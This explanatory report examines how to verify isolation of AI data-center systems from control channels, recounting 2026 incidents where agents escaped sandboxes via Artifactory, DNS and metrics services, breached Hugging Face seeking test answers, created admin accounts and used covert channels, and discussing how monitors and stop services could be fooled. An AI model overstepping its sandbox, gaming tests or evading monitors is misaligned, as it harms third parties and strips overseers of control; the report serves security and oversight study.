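# Verifying the physical isolation of AI training, serving and monitoring systems from control channels

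## What must be kept apart in an AI data center, and what a verifier has to show

Verifying the physical isolation of an AI system means checking, on the installed equipment, whether the computers that train, run or monitor AI models lack the connections their owner says they lack. Some of those connections lead to the internet. Others are control channels, which are paths that carry commands, settings, updates or stop orders to the machines running AI models, or that would let those machines reach the systems issuing them. Nuclear inspectors have checked such claims for decades, but AI developers have only recently started making them, mostly after security incidents. OpenAI stopped giving its most capable models internet access during training after models twice got out of closed environments in 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over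 security risks*.

### The layout of an AI data center

The basic unit is the server, a computer mounted in a rack with others. An AI server carries accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, of which the best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU). One accelerator cannot train a large model, so operators wire thousands together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes two layers of wiring. Very fast links such as NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network such as InfiniBand joins the racks. Together these links form the internal fabric. East-west traffic is data moving between machines over this fabric, and north-south traffic is data crossing the data center's outer boundary.

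Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators and the network that connects them. The storage zone holds training data and finished models, and often draws on outside sources. The access zone connects the data center to outside networks. Users and administrators log in there, bulk data passes through transfer machines, and an AI gateway routes customers' requests to the right servers. In the management zone, administrators run the job schedulers, the login and name-lookup services, and the logging and security monitoring for the rest of the data center.

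The servers are also connected to a separate management network through baseboard management controllers. Each server contains one of these small computers, which can control it even when the server is switched off. Administrators use them to cut and restore power, install firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) and change how the machine starts up. The controllers work independently of the server's operating system, so software running in it cannot be relied on to detect their misuse. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including complete remote takeover through insecure interfaces and attacks that cross from the controller into the server.

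The building's power and cooling systems have their own computers. An OpenAI job advertisement for a data center controls engineer lists three kinds, for industrial supervision, electrical power monitoring and building management. Guo and Tomlinson leave this equipment to a separate NIST effort, though they note that an attack on it can take down the AI service. A map of control channels should include this equipment from the start, because a system that can cut the power to a rack can stop whatever the rack is doing.

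### Where training, serving and monitoring run

Training occupies the computing zone for weeks or months while the accelerators adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights). At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, Guo and Tomlinson write, and one failed machine can halt a run. Operators therefore authorize software to intervene. For example, the recovery engine in NVIDIA's Mission Control works with the job scheduler to detect, isolate and resolve disruptions in the background of large training jobs. In reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, the model may also write and run code, usually inside a sandbox, which is software that restricts what the code can access.

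Serving means running a finished model to answer requests. It uses the same kinds of hardware, behind the AI gateway. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI keeps its customer-facing systems apart from its research systems and has separate tools for taking down a deployed model.

Monitoring AI models is a large computing job, and unless the designers take care, it will share servers, fabric and management network with the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power, and a serious finding triggers a page to the safety, security and research staff. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computing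 power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) that it monitors.

| Activity | Where it runs | Control channels that reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Accelerators in the computing zone, fed from storage | Job scheduler, recovery software, stop service, baseboard management controllers, power and cooling controls |
| Serving | Accelerators behind the AI gateway | Gateway rules, model updates, take-down commands, baseboard management controllers, power and cooling controls |
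| Monitoring | Partly beside the model, partly on other accelerators, with staff at the end | Detector updates and settings, alerting systems, baseboard management controllers, power and cooling controls |

The management controllers and the building controls appear in every row. Someone who took over either one could interfere with a model and its monitor at the same time.

### Terms

People in this field use "separate" and "isolated" for several different properties, and much of the disagreement about particular facilities arises because people mean different ones.

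Physical separation uses distance, barriers or separate equipment to ensure that no shared wire or device joins two systems. For example, a training cluster and a customer-serving cluster would qualify if they were in different rooms and each had its own switches, cables and management network. The main NIST catalog of security controls is looser and counts components in separate racks of one room as having a degree of physical separation. Two racks joined by a cable would not meet the stricter definition above.

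Logical separation keeps two systems apart by software settings on shared equipment, such as firewall rules or virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real one). For example, one network switch can carry both training data and management commands, with a configuration that stops the two from mixing. Logical separation is cheap and flexible, but one wrong setting undoes it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage from the NIST catalog that rates separation enforced by hardware as stronger than separation enforced by software. This draft standard, from the nonprofit Security Level 5 Task Force, describes how to protect AI systems against the most capable states.

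An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. For example, a cluster is air-gapped if it receives its data only on drives that staff carry in by hand. Whether a system qualifies depends on what counts as outside. Thiergart and colleagues call their proposed network air-gapped, though it may span several data centers and a remote office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted lines. They list as an open question whether such long-distance lines can be secured against state attackers.

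Electrical isolation connects two circuits through a device that stops a fault in one from spreading to the other. Optical fiber between two racks does this because it carries light and no current. A power surge in one rack can't reach the other through the fiber, but commands can. When an engineer calls a link "isolated" in this sense, an attacker may still be able to use it.

Identification means marking each cable, device and enclosure so that an inspector can see which system it belongs to. For example, every management cable might have a red sleeve and a label at both ends. Chips can also be identified electronically. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to be authenticated using keys fixed in the hardware during manufacture. An inspector could then confirm which chip is responding, but not where the cable connected to it goes.

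Two systems are independent if no single failure or compromise of one disables the other. Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, wherever a line leaves a facility, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

### Three things "isolated" can mean

A developer that calls a cluster isolated may mean that nothing inside can reach the outside, which is how most people understand the word. Isolation in this sense would prevent a model from attacking other companies' systems and a thief from copying the weights out. It is also the claim behind a policy of training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes supporting this kind of isolation with sandboxes, virtual machines, and network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models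 to look for ways through these barriers.

The developer may instead be claiming that nothing inside the cluster can reach the systems that control or monitor it. Disconnecting the internet does not help with this, because the traffic is east-west, meaning it runs between machines inside the data center. A model in a cluster with no outside line might still be able to connect to a baseboard management controller, to the job scheduler and start more copies of itself, or to the log store and delete the record of what it did. OpenAI went some way toward this claim in its August 2026 account, writing that its network controls are designed so that compromising one workload does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

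The most demanding claim is that the control and monitoring systems will keep working even if an intruder compromises the machines they oversee. A monitor that the intruder cannot reach can still fail if the intruder controls something it depends on, such as a shared login service, a shared power feed, or the server that supplies its readings. For example, a detector that inspects a model's internal activity has to get that activity from the machine running the model, so an intruder who controls the machine may be able to feed the detector false readings while its software runs normally.

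Raj describes how OpenAI's central stop service, Control Room, works. Control Room gives each research job an ID, which the job sends to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor reports its ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated and refuses the engine's later requests for it. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' code is scattered and changes often, while the engine has few, uniform code paths.

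So the stop order still works if the research job is compromised. It is much less clear that it works if the engine is compromised, because the engine both requests permission and enforces any refusal. Stopping a compromised engine would require a channel independent of the engine, such as a management controller that can cut the server's power.

A cluster can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. If it has a perfect air gap and its monitor shares a server with the model, it is isolated from the outside, but its controls probably would not survive a compromise of that server. A cluster that serves customers cannot be isolated from the outside, but its operator can still keep the model away from its controls and keep those controls running if the model's servers are compromised.

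### Why some links have to stay open

The simplest reason is that a model that answers the public must receive prompts and send back replies, so serving always needs a north-south connection. Thiergart and colleagues leave ordinary customer service out of their network, which covers development, training and internal use and contains no component that the public can reach. They do this partly because they expect more of a model's value to come from work inside the company as models begin to automate AI research.

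Researchers need access as well. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. The SL5 draft instead extends the secured network to the researchers' office, which would have to be built to the standard of a government facility for secret material.

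Monitoring systems are awkward to isolate because their connections exist for safety. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, Business Standard reports. The company then had AI agents attack its own environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched and tightened these services, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company describes complete isolation as unfeasible for now because certain monitoring and testing processes need outside connections.

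A monitor inside the same building also needs a link, though a shorter one, because it can't monitor the model's machines without receiving information from them.

Stop orders have the same property, and the Control Room design only partly gets around it. Control Room fails closed, which means that if the service is unavailable, the engine gets no permission and produces no output. An attacker who cuts the cable therefore halts the model. But the model can't run without the cable, which carries messages from the engine toward the system that commands it, the direction that the claim about control systems was supposed to rule out. The link also causes the time lag, because OpenAI's engines briefly store recent permissions to avoid overloading the service with requests, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds.

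(Control Room and the models are not independent in the strict sense either, because an outage of the one halts the other on purpose. Safety requires independence in the opposite direction only: trouble among the models must not disable the stop service.)

For a working AI data center, the isolation claim has to be that only specified messages, sent over specified links, can reach the controls. Engineers can restrict these links with hardware that passes data in only one direction or caps the data rate, but they cannot eliminate every link.

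### What verification adds to a design

A building may differ from even an excellent design. Someone might plug in a cable during a repair and forget to remove it, or a contractor might connect the cooling controls to an office network for convenience. Verification means checking for such differences, and it requires more than the design.

The first requirement is a stated boundary. A verifier cannot check the claim "our training cluster is isolated" until the owner has said which rooms, racks, networks and building systems are inside. Drawing the boundary is hard, partly because developers now train single models across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which joins distant data centers with dedicated fiber. Their draft covers only the computing environment, so a boundary copied from it would leave out power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues require perimeter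 walls to stay intact where utility lines pass through, but they have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secured areas share.

Inside the boundary, the owner needs a list of permitted connections, with everything else forbidden. Security engineers call this a deny-all, permit-by-exception policy. The NIST catalog applies it to software and notes that it can also cover network ports, protocols and addresses. For physical isolation, the list would contain cables and devices. The entry for a fiber that carries log data outward, for example, would record the two ports it connects, the type of data, the direction and the reason it is permitted.

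The verifier must then show that the list of connections is complete, which is nearly all of the difficulty. An inspector can easily check a listed connection by looking at it, but showing that no unlisted one exists means searching for something that may not be there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for states checking each other's compliance with rules on AI. Inspectors must show that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and separately that there are no undeclared uses. OpenAI does the second task on its own systems with software, constantly checking whether any models are running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Such a check can find only what the company's own software can detect, which may not include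 an unrecorded cable. Physical inspection, in which people trace the installed equipment by hand, is meant to find what the software misses.

A complete list can also become outdated. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits cover a single moment, while AI data centers change all the time, and they recommend building in continuous checks from the start. Where hardware fails every day, technicians open racks and reseat cables every day, so an accurate list may be wrong within a month.

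The last requirement is a checker who did not build the facility. In terms borrowed from arms control and cryptography, the prover claims that its facility is isolated, and the verifier checks the claim. Under the SL5 draft, the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, so the prover and verifier work for the same employer. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

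The prover may not be one party either. OpenAI's *GPT Infra Technical Program Manager*, a job advertisement, describes computing capacity from large cloud companies, firms that rent out data center space, and other third-party operators. The developer may be the only party that knows what its software does, and the landlord the only one that knows how the data center is cabled. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators, each of whom has something to protect from the others.

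A verifier's confidence in the evidence depends on whose instruments produced it. A log from the prover's own servers can help detect carelessness but is of very little use against deceit. Baker and colleagues sort the equipment in their proposals by whether the verifier trusts it, and they want both sides to vet any device that intercepts traffic between chips. They also expect that a determined state could get around the methods that rely on chips or on attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on both.

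## How isolation enforced by software failed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and two outside testers discovered that AI models had been acting on the public internet from environments where staff believed this was impossible or had told the models not to do it. The barriers were software settings, and in one case only a written instruction to the model, rather than physical disconnection.

### OpenAI's July evaluation

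ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, without its usual cyber safeguards, and believed the sandboxes kept the models away from the internet and OpenAI's internal systems. The models still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally, instead of from public websites. Artifactory itself had internet access, which it needed to download the packages. This was the connection OpenAI overlooked, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

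OpenAI (2026) wrote in a July 28 update that the environment gave the models no direct internet access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that the models had limited network access so that they could install resources (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Both statements are correct, but "no direct access" is a weak claim because it does not rule out indirect access. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and the agent's traffic then left through Artifactory.

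Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on May 26. Around that time an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with others, which OpenAI had not intended either. The leaders who later handled the incident did not understand how much this mattered. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

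On July 4 the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew a login that many workloads had shared, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for answers to their test questions. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the breach only after its own security alert on July 19, when the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. On July 20, 55 days after the first unintended access, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running.

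On July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models involved. On July 29, they found and shut down another saved version from that family, which had little traffic. They had missed it for six days even though they wanted to stop everything and had good reason to search thoroughly.

OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated this sandbox. An inspector checking the sandbox's connections would have found a link to Artifactory, an approved internal service, and might reasonably have accepted it. To find the gap, the inspector would have had to list everything Artifactory connected to, then do the same for each of those systems, to check that every path ended inside the boundary.

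By July 19, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and they used it to create new public entry points in the company's cloud account, potentially exposing some internal systems to internet traffic. The models also created 22 administrator accounts, which responders removed. Because the agents could add connections with a command, a list of connections could have become wrong minutes after someone checked it. Inspectors of wiring rarely face this problem, since adding such a connection to a physically separate system would take a person with a cable.

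Some of the earlier confidence may have come from sandboxes that had never leaked only because the models inside them gave up easily. In an account of a different model, built for long tasks, OpenAI writes that previous models would stop when they hit a restriction, while the new one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Impossible tasks seem to have made this behavior worse in July. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

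### The outside testers

Two other incidents came to light within days of the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI (2026) described both on August 4, and most of what follows comes from its account.

On July 25, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, started an evaluation in which agents attacked a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Only the task description restricted them to the simulation. It named the networks they could attack and several they could not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, and it considers this omission a possible cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the events, which involved real outside accounts and services, and another laboratory's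 models accounted for the other 17. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

This case had no isolation to verify, because the connection was open on purpose. An inspector could have confirmed only that a boundary was written in the prompt.

The other tester, a security company called Irregular, intended its evaluations to be offline and told the models they were, but someone had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real web domain, so a model attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation. OpenAI stresses that the model did not need a sophisticated escape to do this. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 and paused the evaluations, but OpenAI does not state in its account how long the networks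 had been open.

Irregular's failure would have been the easiest of the 2026 failures to catch, because trying to load a public web page from inside the test network would probably have exposed it. The models had been told there was no internet connection, and the staff evidently believed there was none.

*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reported that Irregular was testing models for several developers, including Anthropic. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment. Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which its models attacked third-party systems or took unsanctioned actions on them, according to Business Standard. Anthropic first limited its newest models' live internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents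 still talk via CPU cache*, which cites TechCrunch. Neither Business Standard nor The Vanguard USA identifies the connections involved or how long they stayed open, so the Anthropic cases show that the problem was not confined to one company but add little else about verification.

### The training run of September 20

After July, OpenAI added the network controls it described in August and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring had not covered the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the newer version would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching such behavior.

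The new arrangements failed on September 20, during a training run that OpenAI believed to be offline. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When the search tool gave it nothing useful, the agent began testing its network access. The web proxy, which filters web traffic, blocked a direct request. But OpenAI had overlooked the name-lookup service (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It was set up to forward lookups to outside servers, and the agent used it to send at least 20 queries to a public chatbot. One was "What is the capital of France," according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

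Name lookup was a path to the outside, although it carries tiny amounts of data and people don't usually think of it as an internet connection. Almost every networked computer uses it, and a list of permitted connections that left it out would have been incomplete.

OpenAI's monitors caught the behavior in under 15 minutes, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) focuses on the failed shutdown, with some justification, since OpenAI's August rule for its most serious alerts expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was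 false.

| Step | July evaluation | September 20 run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sign noticed | Late May, about when the access began | Under 15 minutes |
| Decision to stop | Declined on June 27; taken on July 20 | Automatic stop failed |
| Activity stopped | 55 days after the first unintended access | About two and a half hours after the alert |

Detection had therefore improved a great deal, and the weak point was now stopping the model. The harm was far smaller, but a model sending more than trivial questions could do a lot of harm in two and a half hours.

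NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's own diagnosis. The company's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but the safety case did not protect against a failed attempt to stop the run. OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers, restricted name lookups to approved domains, and abandoned training of that model. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades made after July had been insufficient.

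### What the red-teaming found

During the pause, OpenAI tried to find the remaining gaps before a model in training did. It red-teamed its own research environments, meaning it had teams of agents attack them, using its models with the strongest hacking ability. OpenAI published the results on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The tests were harsh in some respects. The agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, and OpenAI gave them source code and configuration details. In some tests it also gave them full control of the host server, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains. Those tests assumed that the sandbox had already failed and the monitors had missed it, leaving only the outer network restrictions. This is a good way to test whether the layers are independent, because it shows what each one does when the others are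 gone.

Agents escaped from virtual machines and, in one test, exchanged information between machines that shared no network link. Most importantly, almost every service OpenAI had kept connected for metrics, logging and authentication had flaws.

Every machine in the cluster has to be able to send data to the monitoring services and ask the identity services to confirm an identity. Some of these services are also connected to the internet, so, like Artifactory in July, they can be reached from the sandbox, are trusted by the firewall and have a link to the outside. In one of the tests that 凤凰网 describes, the way out was a metrics service's own connection, which the firewall allowed.

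OpenAI can't cut the links without losing some of its ability to monitor the models. The September safety case had treated isolation and monitoring as separate safeguards, so that if one failed the other would catch the problem. They are not independent if the route out runs through the monitoring system. An intruder who takes over a logging service might gain both a route to the internet and some control over the records that would reveal the intrusion. None of the reports describes a model doing this in a real training run, but verifiers ought to worry about this case most.

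OpenAI summarized the results more favorably. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, it wrote that the agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. The agents could still have found routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would notice. The monitors did notice one on September 20, but the run continued for hours after the alert.

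### The offline environment and its layers

OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1. It now trains its frontier models in what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of web pages where agents can practice searching, browsing and using applications. The agents keep their browsers and coding tools, but can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation and will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not described those safeguards.

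A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI did not just unplug the network cable. OpenAI still needs its monitoring and login links, so its isolation depends on the following layers, which the company and news reports describe.

| Layer | What it restricts | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted container | Which files and programs the model's code can touch | Operating system settings |
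| Lightweight virtual machine | Access to the physical server underneath | Software on the server |
| Firewalls, security groups and network segments | Which machines and outside addresses the server can contact | Rules on network equipment or in cloud software |
| Identity and permission controls | Which cloud services an account can use | Account settings |
| Monitoring with a stop mechanism | How long forbidden activity continues | Software, with staff behind it |

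All of these are logical rather than strictly physical separation, though some may run on dedicated equipment. A firewall can be a separate box, for example, but it still connects the two sides and relies on its rules to keep them apart. OpenAI wrote in November that its perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It presumably meant that the rules forbid all but a few approved connections, since it can't have meant an air gap given the links it had kept.

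Logical layers still have value. In September OpenAI closed the gap and added a second block within days, which would have been harder if the fix had meant rewiring a building. Several layers are also better than one, provided they fail independently. It is doubtful that they met this condition in July, because a sufficiently powerful administrator account could change both the network boundary and the machines inside it. In its technical report, OpenAI promises controls that prevent workloads and compromised services from altering their own boundaries. That promise matters more to an inspector than the number of layers, and an inspector can check it by asking which accounts can change each layer and whether any account can change them all.

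Someone has to add web pages to the offline world's store and refresh them. If staff copy the pages in through a separate, occasional process, the store gives the models no path to the internet. But if a server fetches them over a live link, that server sits between the models and the internet, much as Artifactory did.

### What an outsider can check

OpenAI has published a good deal about the July incident, including a timeline with entries timed to the minute, and outsiders have confirmed parts of its account. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, reproduced the flaws and tested the patches with OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, validated key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated why the models behaved as they did, not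 whether the network is now closed.

This evidence establishes that the failures happened, but it is much weaker on whether the repairs worked. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators warned they had not verified all the fixes. Anyone can inspect a patch to open-source software, but only OpenAI and its suppliers can see the firewall rules, the remaining links and the cluster's wiring. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI's statements and logs for whether the list of connections is complete. More past leaks were still coming to light in late September, when the company confirmed that its models had also accessed information from US government websites during training and evaluation.

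Continuous red-teaming, which OpenAI has since adopted, partly fills this gap. It suits a system made of settings because it can run as often as the settings change. According to the technical report, holes often appear through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, so proving a boundary once is not enough. But a failed attack shows only that the red team's agents did not find a hole with the computing power they had. The model in training may also turn out more capable than the models that tested its sandbox, though the red team has the source code, which a model in training should not have.

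Testing on copies is a bigger limitation for claims about physical isolation. A copy built from configuration files reproduces only the connections those files record. If a contractor has plugged an unrecorded cable into the real cluster, the copy won't include it, so the agents attacking the copy can't find it.

OpenAI now counts large-scale red-teaming among the evidence in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September failure, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the new and complex behavior that emerges as models grow more capable. That explains why a model is hard to predict, but it is a weaker reason for not knowing where a cluster's cables go,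 which nuclear inspectors have had to establish for their own plants.

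## How nuclear plants separate and label safety circuits, and how inspectors check

The owner of a nuclear plant must show that no single failure can prevent a safe reactor shutdown, and much of the evidence concerns cables. In the United States, Class 1E is the safety classification for electrical circuits and equipment that are essential to emergency shutdown, core cooling, and sealing and cooling the containment building, or that otherwise prevent a significant release of radioactive material. Engineers sort this equipment into groups called divisions. Two divisions are redundant if each can do the same safety job without the other. At Washington Nuclear Plant Unit 2 (WNP-2), for example, a low-pressure spray system and one loop of the heat removal system back each other up in cooling the core, according to *WNP-2 Electrical Separation Practices* (1983), the plant's written rules for its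 cables.

### The Browns Ferry fire

Redundant divisions protect a reactor only if no single event can disable them both. On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall beside the cable spreading room, the space under the control room where cables from all over the plant converge. One of them held a candle near a seal to check for drafts. A draft pulled the flame into the foam sealant, which caught fire.

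The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of which belonged to safety systems. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems, including ones meant to back each other up, because their cables ran through the same area. Operators used pumps outside the emergency systems to keep the core covered with water, and the reactor shut down without a significant release of radiation.

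The weakness at Browns Ferry was in the cable routes, and before the fire an inspector could have found it only by following the cables. A count of the emergency pumps would have shown that all of them were there. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had published the first edition of its separation standard, IEEE 384, in 1974, but Browns Ferry had been designed years earlier.

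### Separating protection from control

US regulations also require plants to keep their protection systems separate from their control systems. The control system adjusts the reactor during normal operation, while the protection system detects dangerous conditions and triggers a shutdown. In an AI data center, the job scheduler is the nearest counterpart to the control system, and the monitors and stop service are the nearest counterparts to the protection system.

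General Design Criterion 24, which dates from the early 1970s, allows some connections between a nuclear plant's protection and control systems, but designers must limit them so that they don't significantly impair safety. The two systems may share a component, but if it fails or staff take it out of service, the remaining protection equipment must still meet all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The same applies if any single part of the control system fails.

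A fault in a shared component can create a dangerous condition and also disable one of the channels that should detect it. For example, the control system might use one of four sensors that measure reactor pressure for the protection system. If that sensor wrongly reads low, the control system may raise the real pressure, and only the other three sensors can detect the rise. Criterion 24 requires those three to be enough to shut the reactor down, even if one of them also fails.

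The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same idea in its inspections. According to the NRC's *Instrumentation and Control (I&C) Systems and Components* (2026), safety functions should stay available even if an accident disables everything else, and should be independent of normal plant control, especially if they protect against control malfunctions. Isolation devices or gateways separate the safety systems from the ordinary control, communication and display systems.

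Plants may soon be able to deviate from the criterion without requesting a formal exemption. The NRC proposed this change for the General Design Criteria in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal also includes an optional, simpler set of quality assurance rules, under which the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers in some cases.

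### IEEE 384 and Regulatory Guide 1.75

Under IEEE 384, engineers can make circuits independent through physical separation or electrical isolation. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.75 describes how far the agency accepts the standard. An owner can propose another method instead of following the guide, but the NRC uses the guide to judge applications for new plants.

The current guide, from February 2005, endorses the 1992 edition of IEEE 384 with several conditions. IEEE published newer editions in 2008 and 2018. In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2016), staff recommended endorsing the 2008 edition, which has better guidance on optical fiber, and estimated that the update would take a fifth of one person's working year. The NRC's instrumentation procedure of April 2026 still lists the 1992 edition, so a company that promises to follow "IEEE 384" should name the year.

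According to IEEE (2018), the 1992 edition shortened some separation distances after the nuclear industry tested the effects of electrical faults in cables. The 2008 edition extrapolated those test results, with a margin, to fiber. The 2018 edition covered the connection points that plants added after the Fukushima accident so that crews could plug in emergency equipment. Plants needed these extra links for emergencies and had to decide who may close them. Staff control them through circuit breakers, under written procedures.

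#### Distances and barriers

Cables run through raceways, which are either open metal trays or enclosed pipes called conduits. The required distance depends on the raceway's type and location. In 1983, WNP-2 used the following minimums between redundant divisions, which predate the shorter distances of 1992. Other plants' figures vary.

| Location | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- |
| General plant areas, open trays | 3 feet horizontally; the vertical distance depends on how many trays are stacked and on automatic fire protection |
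| General plant areas, both raceways enclosed | No set distance, but they must not touch |
| Cable spreading room, open trays | 1 foot horizontally, 3 feet vertically |
| Cable spreading room, a conduit and an open tray | 1 inch and a barrier if the conduit is below or beside the tray; 3 feet if it is above |
| Inside a cabinet or control panel | 6 inches, or a barrier or isolation device |
| Underground ducts | 18 inches horizontally, with no crossings |

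The cable spreading room has shorter separation distances because it must also have automatic fire detection and suppression. Without them, the distances for general plant areas apply. A conduit above an open tray needs more separation from it than a conduit below, presumably because flames rise.

An inspector can't check these distances by measurement alone, because the 3-foot rule assumes only two raceways, with nothing between them that could help a fire spread. If there are more raceways, engineers have to consider the whole arrangement.

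Where there isn't enough room to keep the divisions far enough apart, the plant installs a barrier between them. Outside cabinets, WNP-2 used solid steel tray covers, sheet metal, fire-resistant insulation and conduit. Inside cabinets, it used metal plates, conduit, and heat-resistant tape or sleeving. The NRC accepts shorter distances for wrapped cables, but asks for a separate analysis or test of each wrapping system.

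#### Isolation devices

Where a safety circuit has to connect to ordinary equipment, the plant uses an isolation device to stop an electrical fault on one side from harming the other. For example, a battery that supplies safety equipment might also supply ordinary lamps. If a lamp circuit shorts, the fuse nearest the lamp must blow before any breaker closer to the battery opens, because opening that breaker would also cut power to the safety equipment.

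The NRC accepts an ordinary breaker or fuse as an isolation device on two conditions. The breaker or fuse nearest a fault must cut the current first, even if every non-safety load faults at once while the safety circuits draw their normal current. The plant must also test the breakers and inspect the fuses at every refueling. The tests matter because a breaker can wear out, and a correct wiring drawing would not show it.

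For signals, WNP-2 used relays and isolation amplifiers, among other devices. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. The magnet's coil can belong to one division and the switch contacts to another, so that no current flows between them. But the relay still passes a command, because current in the coil operates the switch.

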